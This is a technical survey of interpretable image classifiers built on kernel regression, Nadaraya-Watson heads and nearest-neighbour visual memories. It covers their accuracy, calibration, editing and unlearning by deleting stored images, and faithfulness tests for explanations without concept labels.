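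The kernel K gives a non-negative similarity between two inputs. Suppose three birds with wings of 10, 12 and 14 cm weigh 20, 30 and 40 grams, and the kernel is e raised to minus the difference in wing length. A bird with 11 cm wings has similarities of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.05 to the three, so its estimated weight is 26 grams.

An average cannot fall outside the range of the known values. For a bird with 16 cm wings, the estimate is 38.5 grams, although the trend in the data suggests 50. Such errors are largest at the edge of the data.

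The estimator can predict a class instead of a number if y_i is 1 when example i belongs to the class and 0 when it doesn't. The estimate is then the class's share of the total similarity, which can be used as a probability. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) uses this version of the estimator and derives bounds on the resulting class probabilities.

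### Why the average fails on pixels

An average over neighbours is only informative if there are neighbours nearby. In one dimension, halving the width of the neighbourhood halves the number of examples in it. In ten dimensions, it leaves about one in a thousand. A wide neighbourhood includes examples that are too different, and a narrow one includes too few. Carnegie Mellon University's *Additive Models* (2019), a set of lecture slides, works out the best compromise. With n examples in p dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

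n^(−4/(4 + p))

We therefore need 100^((4 + p)/5) examples in p dimensions to match the error that 100 examples give in one. That is 251 in two dimensions and 63,096 in eight, and *The curse of dimensionality* lists the same numbers for a closely related method. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, for which the formula gives a number with more than 1,200 digits. The formula leaves out constants and assumes that the examples fill the space, which photographs don't, so this number only shows that collecting more photographs can't solve the problem.

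*Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses the estimator for random points on a sphere. In one example, with 200 dimensions and about 485 million points, the paper's formula puts the estimate at only 43% of the true value. Each simulation at this scale took around 90 hours on a 32-core computer.

Distance between raw pixels is also a poor measure of similarity. A photograph of a dog can be further from a slightly shifted copy of itself than from a photograph of a different animal. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), classifiers that compare images use a deep network first because pixel distances are not meaningful.

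Feature vectors are shorter than images, but with 128 features, the number of examples required by the formula still has more than 50 digits. The method works because training can arrange the features so that images of one class lie close together. The label then hardly changes within a neighbourhood, so a few stored examples can represent the whole class.

### From distances to class probabilities

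Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, put the old estimator in place of a network's linear classification head. The backbone turns the new image into a feature vector z and each stored image into a vector z_i. The labelled images whose labels the head averages form the support set. Image i gets the weight

w_i = exp(−‖z − z_i‖/τ) / Σ_j exp(−‖z − z_j‖/τ)

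where ‖z − z_i‖ is the Euclidean distance between the vectors and τ is the temperature. This is a softmax over negative distances, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The probability of a class is the sum of the weights of its images.

Suppose that the support set contains two cardinals and two tanagers, which are also red birds, and that τ is 1:

| Stored image | Distance | exp(−distance) | Weight |
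|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal A | 1 | 0.368 | 0.474 |
| Cardinal B | 2 | 0.135 | 0.174 |
| Tanager A | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Tanager B | 3 | 0.050 | 0.064 |

The two cardinals have a combined weight of 0.648, so the model predicts a cardinal with a probability of 64.8%.

The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. At τ = 0.5, the nearest images count for more and the cardinal's probability rises to 75%. At τ = 2, it drops to 58%. The probability also depends on the choice of distance, and squared distances would give 79% for the same four images.

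### Training with random companions

A linear head learns a weight for every feature and class. The Nadaraya-Watson (NW) head has nothing to learn, so training changes only the backbone. For each training image, Wang and Sabuncu draw a random support set from the rest of the training data, making sure that it includes the image's own class. They compute the class probabilities and adjust the backbone to lower the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. In the example, the loss for a true cardinal is 0.43. Training can reduce it by moving the photograph and the stored cardinals closer together, or by moving the tanagers away.

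The support set changes at every training step, so the backbone can't adapt to a particular one. This lets the user pick the support set after training.

For most datasets, Wang and Sabuncu compared four training images at a time with ten stored images each. On bird photographs, this gave an error rate of 46.6%. Using the same 40 comparisons for one training image and 40 stored ones raised the error rate to 54.7%. Using them for 20 training images with two stored ones each raised it to 58.2%, probably because the model had too few images of other classes to compare each one with.

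After training, the user can choose between four modes:

- Full mode compares the new image with every training image.
- Random mode uses the same number of randomly chosen images from each class.
- Cluster mode groups the feature vectors of each class with k-means and stores only the centres of the groups.
- Closest-cluster mode replaces each centre with the nearest real training image.

Cluster mode has no picture to show the user because each centre is an average of many feature vectors and doesn't correspond to any photograph. Closest-cluster mode selects actual photographs, which the user can see. With one image per class, it tends to select a typical example, such as a bird in a common pose, whereas a set of nine includes varied poses and backgrounds.

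### What each stored image changes

Wang and Sabuncu also measure how much a prediction depends on each stored image. Removing an image takes its weight w out of the sum, and the remaining weights, which now add up to 1 − w, have to be rescaled. If the true class had probability p, its new probability is

p′ = (p − w)/(1 − w) if the removed image belongs to the true class

p′ = p/(1 − w) if it belongs to another class

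The support influence of the image is the resulting change in the loss, ln(p/p′). A positive value means that the image was helping. If the photograph in the example really shows a cardinal, the results are:

| Removed image | New probability of cardinal | Support influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal A | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Cardinal B | 0.57 | +0.12 |
| Tanager A | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| Tanager B | 0.69 | −0.07 |

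Without the nearest cardinal, the model would predict a tanager. Without the nearest tanager, it would be much more confident in the right answer.

The calculation requires the true label. If the bird is in fact a tanager, removing cardinal A lowers the loss by 0.64 instead of raising it by 0.67. Developers can therefore use support influence to examine mistakes on labelled images, but it can't help a user who doesn't know what a photograph shows.

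Wang and Sabuncu prove that influence rises with weight among images of the true class and falls with weight among all other images. The weights and class labels therefore determine the ranking by influence, which lists images of the true class from highest to lowest weight, then the others from lowest to highest.

Support influence also does not show how an image affected training. The calculation removes a stored image from the average but leaves the backbone unchanged, even if that image helped shape the features. Koh and Liang's 2017 influence functions estimate how a training image affected the learned weights, but they rely on approximations and on assumptions about the loss that deep networks often violate.

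### Accuracy and calibration in 2022

Wang and Sabuncu compared the NW head with a linear head on the same backbones, training each model three times from random weights instead of starting with a network trained on ImageNet. Starting from random weights explains the high error rates in the table, since CUB has only about 29 training photographs per species. The figures are for a ResNet-18, with the NW head in full mode.

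| Collection | Training images | Error, linear | Error, NW | Calibration error, linear | Calibration error, NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 5,794 | 49.8% | 47.0% | 20.2% | 3.3% |
| Dogs | 12,000 | 37.4% | 38.1% | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 47.0% | 43.0% | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 49.4% | 39.9% | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 15.4% | 17.7% |

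A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. It should be right about 80% of the time on photographs it classifies with 80% confidence. To compute the calibration error, Wang and Sabuncu grouped the predictions by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

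The NW head did best on small collections of similar classes. Wang and Sabuncu suggest that similar classes lie close together in feature space, so a stored image of the wrong class still receives some weight and keeps the probabilities moderate. The linear head was better on both measures on CIFAR-100, where the classes differ more, which may favour its straight boundaries.

Calibration is a weak reason to prefer the NW head, because temperature scaling gives a linear head most of the same advantage on birds much more simply. This standard correction divides a trained model's scores by a single number chosen on separate images. It reduced the linear head's calibration error on birds to 2.7%, compared with 2.5% for an NW head in cluster mode with the same correction. On aircraft, the corrected linear head was the better calibrated of the two, at 4.4% against 5.2%.

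Small support sets worked almost as well as the full training set when Wang and Sabuncu chose them carefully. With one stored vector per bird species, the error was 46.6% in cluster mode, 47.8% in closest-cluster mode and 51.5% in random mode. Predicting a bird's species took 4.00 milliseconds with the linear head, 4.05 with one stored vector per species, 4.78 with ten and 7.76 in full mode. These times assume the features of all stored images have been computed in advance.

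The researchers also tried a larger collection, with 500,000 training photographs of 10,000 species. With a ResNet-50 and ten centres per species, the NW head had an error of 42.5%, against 43.7% for the linear head.

A later comparison with stronger backbones was less favourable. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs. On the same collection of dogs, the NW head reached 85.2% accuracy and the ordinary network 87.2%. On chest x-rays, where the backbone started from random weights, the figures were 79.3% and 79.8%. The NW head loses some accuracy, but less than many concept bottlenecks do, and it needs no labels beyond the classes.

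### How many images make up an explanation

An NW head uses its weights to calculate the prediction from the feature vectors, so the weights describe that step exactly. Displaying only the ten most similar images can still mislead, because the rest of the support set may have most of the total weight.

Suppose that a photograph of a crow is at a distance of 5 from each of the 29 stored crows and 10 from each of the other 5,765 birds in the training set. Each crow then has 148 times the weight of any other bird, and the model correctly predicts a crow. But the crows together have only 43% of the weight, and the other 57% comes from thousands of birds that hardly resemble the photograph. The ten crows that a screen might show have 15%.

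Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−Σ w_i ln w_i)

If k images share the weight equally, the perplexity is k. It is 3.3 for the four birds in the earlier example and almost 1,200 for the crow.

The KernelICL model classifies rows of tables instead of images. It builds on TabICL, a network that takes a labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. TabICL's last step is a small neural network that is hard to interpret. KernelICL replaces it with a weighted average of the labels in the table. It also processes the labelled rows a second time in the same way as the new ones, so that identical rows always get identical vectors and the distance between vectors has a clear meaning.

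On 55 datasets, the version with a Gaussian kernel reached an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 83.1% for a single TabICL model. Its perplexity averaged about 29% of the number of labelled rows. With 10,000 labelled rows, that is equivalent to using about 2,900 equally weighted examples, which is too many to inspect. A version that always averages five rows is easy to inspect but reached only 81.3% accuracy.

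For tables, using the weighted average barely reduces performance, and keeping the explanation short enough to read reduces it by between one and two points. Wang and Sabuncu didn't measure perplexity for images. Their closest-cluster mode limits a bird explanation to 200 photographs, one per species, which is still a long list.

### Heads that give up the plain average

Other recent methods change how the stored examples combine. Tip-Adapter adapts CLIP to a new task with a few labelled images per class and no training. Bendou, Ouasfi and colleagues (2025), in *ProKeR*, show that it contains a modified Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Its score for class c is

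score_c = CLIP's text score + α Σ exp(−(β/2) ‖z − z_i‖²)

where the sum covers the stored images of class c, α sets how much they count and β plays the role of an inverse temperature. Tip-Adapter doesn't divide by the total similarity, and it adds the match between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a crow". The stored images are therefore only part of the explanation.

Bendou and colleagues trace some of Tip-Adapter's errors to the weakness at the edge of the data seen in the wing example. Their alternative, kernel ridge regression, calculates coefficients for all stored images together, so that the model fits the images' labels while staying close to CLIP's original predictions. It was on average 3.94 percentage points more accurate than earlier training-free methods on 11 image collections. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan note that in high dimensions, kernel ridge regression can also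 need far fewer examples than a direct average.

Kernel regression achieves this gain but loses the simple explanation. Suppose the store holds one crow and one gull, with a similarity of 0.5, and CLIP's own scores are zero. With a moderate penalty (λ = 1 in the paper's formula), the crow's coefficient for the class "crow" is 0.53 and the gull's is −0.13. The gull counts against "crow" by an amount that depends on its similarity to the stored crow. With thousands of images, each coefficient depends on all the others, so a user can no longer read the prediction as a vote among neighbours.

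Non-negative kernel regression still predicts by a vote among neighbours. It weights the neighbours so that their combination is as close as possible to the new example, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. *GraphNNK* (2026) uses it in place of a linear head to classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The method takes the relations among the neighbours into account, and each prediction can be traced to the examples with non-zero weights.

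### Similar in what respect

Wang and Sabuncu's model misclassified a photograph of a Barberton daisy as a sunflower. The most similar stored images were sunflowers. When the researchers ranked the stored images by support influence, the most helpful ones were Barberton daisies of other colours, and the sunflowers were the most harmful. They concluded that the model had relied on colour and shape, which were misleading for this flower.

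That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers reached it by looking at the pictures, while the head computed a distance between two lists of numbers. As with a prototype, the match doesn't show which property mattered, and with whole photographs it could also be the lighting, the background or the camera angle. Someone else might notice a different shared property in the same flowers and have no way to check it. Wang and Sabuncu didn't test what people infer from such pictures.

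Some shared properties are easy to miss. Wolf and colleagues describe a new photograph of two dogs that was unusually similar to a stored photograph, also of two dogs. It was less similar to stored photographs of a single dog of the same breed. The feature vector evidently recorded the number of dogs, which has nothing to do with breed. A user who saw only that the breeds matched would have taken the high weight as good evidence.

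In tables, the named columns can partly show how neighbours are similar. Miftachov and colleagues looked at each patient's five nearest neighbours in a set of diabetes records. KernelICL's neighbours were much more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors, than those from an ordinary nearest-neighbour method, but less alike in skin thickness. For photographs, the same check would require the concept labels that the method was meant to avoid.

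The NW head also can't indicate that nothing in its support set resembles the image, because its weights depend only on the differences between distances. If all four distances in the cardinal example were 100 units longer, the weights would be the same. A photograph of a teapot could therefore be classified as a cardinal with a probability of 64.8%, and the explanation would show cardinal A as the closest match. Wolf and colleagues raise this objection and note that it applies even to images manipulated to deceive the model. Showing the distances next to the weights would help, but users would have to know which distances are normal.

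### The backbone behind the distances

Kernel regression is only the last step of the calculation. The backbone is still an ordinary deep network, and the explanation depends on the distances it produces. Khan and colleagues point out that with an unconstrained backbone, a tiny change in the pixels can cause an arbitrarily large change in the feature vector. Two photographs that look identical to a person could therefore have completely different neighbours.

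Khan and colleagues address this by limiting how much the backbone can stretch distances. If it stretches them by a factor of at most L near an image, and the head's prediction stays the same for any feature vector within a distance ε, then the prediction also stays the same for any image within ε/L. With ε = 2 and L = 4, for example, that distance is 0.5. They train the backbone to stay within such a limit on slightly noisy copies of the training images. On handwritten digits with deliberately misleading changes, combining this training with heads that compare an image with learned prototypes kept accuracy at about 53%, while all models with an unconstrained backbone failed almost completely. However, the training doesn't guarantee the limit, and a stable distance can still be based on the wrong property.

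Choosing the support set is another way to influence which images a model treats as similar. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, and a model may learn to treat two samples as similar because they share a stain. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2023) draws each support set from a single hospital during training. All the images in the set then have the same stain, whether or not they show a tumour, so the stain can't help tell the classes apart. With random support sets for the final predictions, accuracy at a new hospital rose from 71.7% to 74.8%. The results varied by more than this between training runs, so the gain is uncertain. The method also requires someone to know in advance which difference between images should not matter.

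### Maps for both pictures

Wolf and colleagues' own model, SIC, stores a few real training images per class and scores each class by adding up their similarities to the new image. It does not divide by the total for all classes, so all scores can be low at once, and one image can belong to several classes. SIC also adds heat maps that show which parts of the new image and of the stored images contribute to the similarity.

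The maps depend on a backbone called a B-cos network. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit does the same with w scaled to length 1, then multiplies the sum by the absolute value of the cosine between x and w (for B = 2, the value that Wolf and colleagues use). If x is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the B-cos output is 1.8. An ordinary unit with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output for this x. Similarly, for any one image, the whole network reduces to a single list of weights, one for each pixel value, and the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the score.

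The maps showed some dubious similarities. A model trained on everyday photographs barely recognised a cat with only one eye visible, apparently because the cats in its stored images had two visible eyes. In a stored photograph of a person, two ceiling lights contributed strongly, perhaps because they resembled eyes. Part of the effect of one stored image for "monitor" came from a keyboard.

SIC reached 83.5% accuracy on the dog images, 3.7 points below the ordinary network and 1.7 below the NW head. On a collection in which one image can have several labels, SIC scored 97.0%, about the same as the ordinary network's 96.7%. The NW head can't handle such images without changes, because its class probabilities always add up to 1.

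The contributions are exact for one image, but the weights change with every image, so a map doesn't describe a general rule. It also has the limits of any heat map. For the daisy, it might highlight the petals in both pictures, which would rule out the background but not separate colour from shape.

### What a user can read and correct

A concept bottleneck and an NW head fail in different ways. The bottleneck shows the user a named property, such as "black wings", and a number for it. As the earlier sections showed, the name can be wrong. The only names an NW head uses are the class labels of its stored images. The user can see these real photographs and exactly how much each one counted towards the prediction, but not what makes them similar to the input image.

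The difference is greatest when the user disagrees with the model. In the first bottleneck example, correcting the value for "black wings" was enough to change the prediction from gull to crow. An NW head might make the same mistake if the crow's shiny wings made the photograph similar to stored images of gulls. The user can see those images and reject them, but has no way to tell the model that the wings are black.

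The available corrections are coarser. Someone who knows the bird must be one of three species can restrict the support set to images of those three, and the head will divide all the weight among them. A user can also drop a stored image that seems to be causing errors, but this also affects later predictions. Removing the sunflowers would correct the prediction for the daisy, but the model could no longer recognise a sunflower.

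## Changing what a classifier knows by changing its stored images

Removing the sunflowers from a support set is a crude correction, but it takes effect immediately and needs no training. In an ordinary classifier, each training photograph influences millions of weights, so the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain without it. If a classifier instead stores its knowledge of the classes as a set of labelled images, a user can edit that knowledge by adding or deleting images. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with all 1.28 million ImageNet training images.

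### A database of feature vectors

Their system, which they call a visual memory, has no training step of its own:

1. A frozen encoder, meaning a finished backbone that nobody trains further, turns every labelled image into a feature vector. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP and DINOv2, a family of backbones that learned from images without labels.
2. A database stores each vector with its label, but not the image.
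3. The encoder processes a new image, and a search finds the k stored vectors at the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).
4. Each of these neighbours votes for its label, and the label with the highest total wins.

The votes can count equally or depend on how close the neighbour is. Distance voting gives a neighbour at distance d the weight exp(−d), so distances of 0.3 and 0.4 give similar weights of 0.74 and 0.67. Softmax voting first divides the distance by a temperature of 0.07, so the closer of these two neighbours counts about four times as much. Softmax voting is the Nadaraya-Watson average restricted to the k nearest images. Rank voting, the researchers' own proposal, ignores the distances and gives the i-th nearest neighbour the weight 1/(2 + i).

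Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a photograph are two crows followed by three gulls. With equal votes, the gulls win three to two. With rank voting, the crows get 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58 and the gulls get 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.51, so the crows win.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy with 10 neighbours and then with 100.

| Encoder | Equal votes | Softmax voting | Rank voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 78.6%, 75.9% | 78.9%, 77.7% | 78.9%, 78.8% |
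| DINOv2, base | 81.8%, 79.6% | 82.0%, 81.3% | 82.1%, 81.9% |
| DINOv2, large | 83.2%, 81.4% | 83.5%, 82.9% | 83.5%, 83.3% |
| CLIP, base | 72.8%, 70.5% | 73.3%, 71.7% | 73.0%, 73.7% |
| CLIP, large | 79.0%, 77.0% | 79.3%, 78.2% | 79.3%, 79.7% |

More distant neighbours are more likely to belong to a different class from the new image, so equal voting becomes less accurate as k grows. Rank voting largely avoids this, but the encoder affects accuracy far more than the voting rule does. Like the weights of an NW head, the rank weights don't show whether any stored image resembles the new one, but the distances can. In a separate test, photographs of unfamiliar classes were clearly further from their 100 nearest neighbours than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

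The best DINOv2 result was 83.6%, compared with 86.3% for a linear head on the same features. Geirhos and colleagues also had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash classify each new image given its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. This reached 88.5%, compared with 69.6% with the image alone. The neighbours evidently provided most of the useful information, but their weights no longer explain the answer, because Gemini chooses the class.

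Newer encoders have raised the accuracy of neighbour voting by about three points. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 86.8% for neighbour voting with its largest model and 89.5% for a linear head on the same features, so neighbour voting still trails by 2.7 points. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, list 86.6% for an encoder trained to imitate several others. They also list 85.8% for one version of DINOv3 and 85.4% for one eight times as large, so a larger encoder doesn't always make neighbour voting more accurate.

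### Adding classes and images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the memory can take in new classes by adding photographs of 64 classes that are not in ImageNet. Without any training, the system then correctly classified 87.4% of new photographs from these classes, choosing among 1,064 labels. Its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 83.6%.

The system can begin to recognize a new class from very few stored images. In a test on 10,000 species of animals and plants, the researchers treated each species in turn as newly discovered and stored 50 images of every other species. With no stored images of the new species, the system placed it in the right genus 35.2% of the time. Storing five to ten images of it substantially improved recognition of the species itself.

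More images also help with familiar classes, though with diminishing returns. For memories of n images, from a thousand to a billion, the ImageNet error of the large DINOv2 encoder roughly followed

error in % = 118 / (log₁₀ n)^0.94

This gives an error of about 42% for a thousand images, 22% for a million and 15% for a billion. The memory needed no training of its own only because the labels for this experiment came from a classifier with 22 billion weights that had already been trained extensively. ImageNet's own 1.28 million images give an error of 16.4%, much lower than the curve predicts for that number. The larger memory was more useful for unusual pictures. On the artworks of ImageNet-R, it raised accuracy from 62.8% to 73.7%, close to the linear head's 74.4%.

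### Deleting an image and correcting a concept

Some stored images repeatedly vote for the wrong class. To find them, Geirhos and colleagues classified every ImageNet training image using the others and counted how often each stored image contributed to a mistake. Deleting the 26,257 images that had contributed to at least 128 mistakes raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%, or about 50 more test photographs classified correctly. Reducing the weight of unreliable images worked better, raising accuracy to 84.1%. An image that had contributed to ten mistakes, for example, kept only 16% of its vote.

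Such a large deletion has so little effect because the next-nearest image takes the place of a deleted neighbour, often with the same label. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, measured the effect of deleting single images, using weaker encoders. Fewer than 0.6% of the ImageNet training images changed any test prediction when deleted. This is partly because many stored images are never used as neighbours. If each of the 50,000 test photographs has ten neighbours, they can involve at most 500,000 stored images, which is less than half of the memory.

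Deleting a stored image differs from correcting a concept mainly in how many photographs the change applies to. Correcting "black wings" in a concept bottleneck affects one photograph, while a deletion applies to every later one. The deletion may change many predictions or none, and the user can't tell which from the entry itself. But the user can check quickly by classifying a set of test images again, which requires no training.

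Deletion is also a poor remedy when the encoder misplaces a whole group of images. Suppose crows with shiny wings end up near gulls, and the five nearest neighbours of one such crow are, in order, gull, gull, crow, crow, gull. Rank voting gives the gulls 0.73 and the crows 0.37. If the user deletes the first gull, another gull may take its place. Adding two labelled photographs of shiny crows is more promising. If they become the two nearest neighbours and push the last two entries out of the top five, the list becomes crow, crow, gull, gull, crow, and the totals swap. This also helps with other shiny crows, but the system may now classify a gull photographed in similar light as a crow. As with the corrected weight for the tench, someone has to check what else the edit has changed.

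### What stays in the encoder

People also delete images for privacy, for example when a patient withdraws consent. Geirhos and colleagues call deletion from a visual memory perfect unlearning if the encoder wasn't trained on the deleted image. Their ImageNet experiments don't meet this condition, because DINOv2 was trained partly on ImageNet. Deleting one of those training images removes its vote in the classification, but the encoder's features still reflect it.

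Methods that make a network forget classes by changing its weights can also leave its features almost unchanged. *Erase at the Core* (2026) gives an example with a photograph of a Rottweiler, a class the network was supposed to forget. After an existing method had altered the network, the photograph's five nearest images in feature space were the same as before, but in a different order.

Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, train a network with later deletions in mind. Their design, MUNKEY, stores two vectors for every training image. The first comes from a frozen encoder and serves as a key for finding neighbours. The second is a learned vector that the classifier takes as input alongside the image. During training, the method sometimes hides the image and sometimes the learned vector, so the classifier can't rely on only one of them. For a new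 image, it retrieves the learned vectors of the nearest neighbours and averages the predictions made with each one. To forget an image, the user deletes its two vectors.

On a set of skin images, with a tenth of the training images deleted, MUNKEY reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for a plain neighbour vote and 76.5% for an ordinary transformer retrained without the deleted images. Deletion took almost no time, while methods that adjust the weights took between 23 seconds and five minutes. But the classifier's weights still come from training that included the deleted images, so Laguna and colleagues describe the separation as a tendency of the design, not a guarantee. They test it with attacks that use a model's confidence to infer whether an image was in its training data.

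### An encoder trained without photographs

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoid the problem by training the encoder only on procedural images, abstract coloured patterns drawn by short computer programs. To make the patterns more varied, they divide one into regions by colour and use these regions as a stencil for combining two others. In the best version, they also blend several of the results. The encoder learns to give similar feature vectors to a whole pattern and to its parts.

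Real images enter the system only through the memory, so deleting one removes all of its influence. The loss in accuracy depends on the task. All the encoders below share the same small design and classify by a vote among neighbours.

| Encoder's training images | ImageNet | CUB | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 55.2% | 83.4% |
| Places | 47.3% | 19.1% | 59.5% |
| Procedural images | 37.9% | 27.1% | 75.2% |
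| None (random weights) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 11.2% |

The procedural encoder did better on birds and flowers than one trained on photographs of places. The researchers suspect that knowing about rooms and landscapes does little to help tell flowers apart. But on ImageNet the procedural encoder scored 31 points lower than the encoder trained on ImageNet, and its 27.1% on CUB is far too low for practical use. The approach works better on medical images. On seven of ten medical collections, at least one procedural encoder matched or beat the best result that ordinarily trained networks achieved in the paper introducing those collections.

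Most of the remaining errors seem to come from objects with dissimilar parts. An encoder trained on photographs learns that the hub and spokes of a wheel belong together because they often appear together, but the procedural encoder gives them different features. It matched a photograph of a kitchen balance to a stored image of a different kind of object with a similar metal surface, dial and pointer. A person would probably agree that the two pictures look alike, so the explanation is reasonable even though the prediction is wrong.

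### Support sets from a single hospital

Training on real photographs can also teach an encoder differences that should not matter, such as the stains in the hospital experiment of Wang and colleagues. With support sets from a single environment, here one hospital, their training minimises

Σ_e Σ_i L(f(x_i, S_e), y_i)

where S_e is a support set from environment e with equally many images of each class, f(x_i, S_e) is the prediction that the Nadaraya-Watson head makes for image x_i from this set, and L is the class loss. Every training image is compared with images from every hospital, including hospitals other than its own.

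Suppose the backbone produces two features. The first is 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, and the second is 2 for a dark stain and 0 for a light one. If the support set mixes hospitals and happens to contain a dark tumour at (1, 2) and light healthy tissue at (0, 0), the head gives "tumour" a probability of 90% for another dark tumour sample at (1, 2). Without the stain feature, the probability would be only 73%, so training with such sets favours features that encode the stain.

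Suppose a lightly stained tumour sample is at (1, 0), and the support set comes from the hospital with dark stains, with a tumour at (1, 2) and healthy tissue at (0, 2). The sample's distances to them are 2 and 2.24, so the probability of "tumour" is 56%. If the backbone dropped the stain feature, the probability would rise to 73%. Training with support sets from a single hospital therefore favours features that ignore the stain.

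Wang and colleagues tested the models on environments or years not in the training data. The heads in the table use all training images as the support set for the final predictions. The F1 score combines the share of melanomas a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. CLOvE, the strongest of the other methods, trains a network to be equally well calibrated in every environment.

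| | Tissue samples, accuracy | Skin lesions, F1 score | Satellite images, accuracy in worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.3% | 58.2% | 32.6% |
| CLOvE | 79.9% | 66.2% | 40.1% |
| Head with mixed support sets | 72.0% | 61.9% | 31.6% |
| Head with one environment per set | 80.0% | 69.6% | 35.0% |

Sets from one environment improved the head on all three tasks, but the head only tied with CLOvE on tissue samples and did worse than CLOvE on satellite images. Averaging separate predictions for each environment raised the satellite result to 37.8%. Part of the gain on skin lesions comes from balancing the classes, since standard training with balanced classes also reached 63.0%. At familiar hospitals, ignoring the stain lowered accuracy on tissue samples from 96.1% to 92.8%.

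Training on the satellite images also has a practical limit, because some regions have few examples of some of the 62 classes. If a region has no example of a class, a support set from that region can't contain the right label for images of that class. The head then gives the right class a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Training has to leave out these comparisons, so it doesn't discourage the features of that class from depending on what is peculiar to the region.

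### Storage, search and the pictures themselves

A memory stores one feature vector per image, so for ImageNet it takes about a thousand times as much space as a linear head, which stores one weight vector per class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues still put the total at only 2 gigabytes for their small encoder. At the same vector length, a billion images would need about 1.5 terabytes.

Their search took four minutes for 50,000 photographs, while a linear head took just under two. Specialised search software can find an image's neighbours among 10 million entries in less than 0.03 milliseconds. Preparing the memory took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, while training the linear head took four days of processor time. The single-hospital method doesn't save training time, because it also trains the backbone. It took 14 hours on the tissue samples, twice as long as standard training.

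Privacy is harder to achieve. A memory can classify images without keeping the pictures, but it needs them to explain its predictions, because users can't interpret a list of 384 numbers. An explanation for one patient may therefore consist of other patients' images. Storing only the vectors doesn't fully solve the privacy problem either. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) points out that if the owner has shared the vectors, a deletion must also hold for the classifiers that recipients train on them. An owner who discards the pictures also can't switch to a better encoder later, because that requires recomputing every stored vector from its image.

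## Testing explanations that have no concept labels to check against

If people have labelled the concepts in a test photograph, researchers can check a model's "black wings" against the label. Prototypes, stored images and directions found in a network's features have no such labels, so researchers ask whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the prediction depends on what the explanation lists, and whether people can understand it.

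An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The bird classifier with car prototypes gives faithful explanations, but people learn nothing about birds from them. The opposite would happen if a classifier recognised gulls by the sea behind them, and a language model, given only the photograph and the classifier's answer, wrote "white body, yellow bill" as the explanation. This is easy to understand but unfaithful, because the classifier would give the same answer with the bill hidden.

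Few researchers test whether their explanations are faithful. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offer explanations that show image parts or whole cases, and only four of those 26 test the explanations for faithfulness.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

Alshami and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting concepts. They set the value of concept k to zero and record how much the score s of the true class changes. The average change over all images of a class is the concept's utility for that class:

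u(k) = average of |s(x) − s(x without k)|

They then delete the concepts one after another, starting with the most useful, and plot the accuracy after each deletion. An insertion curve starts with all concepts set to zero and restores them in the same order.

Suppose a model has four concepts and its gull score is always 1.5. The table shows how much each concept adds to the crow score for four photographs of crows.

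| Photograph | Black wings | Straight bill | Dark legs | Grass | Crow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Utility | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | |

With all four concepts, the model classifies every photograph correctly. Without "black wings", the crow scores fall to 2, 4, 3 and 0, and accuracy drops to 75%. Deleting "straight bill" as well leaves only the second photograph correctly classified, and deleting "dark legs" brings accuracy to zero. The area under this deletion curve is 0.375 if the share of deleted concepts runs from 0 to 1. Deleting the concepts in the opposite order would keep accuracy at 100% until the last step, for an area of 0.875. On the insertion curve, restoring "black wings" is enough for the model to classify all four photographs correctly.

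Alshami and colleagues applied this test to five models that need no human concept labels. DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM find concepts with sparse autoencoders, and MSAE and CFM use a nested (Matryoshka) version. DCBM clusters cut-out image regions, and SALF-CBM scores phrases at each position in the image. For most models and datasets, accuracy fell sharply after a few deletions, but it fell more gradually for CFM on CUB and PartImageNet.

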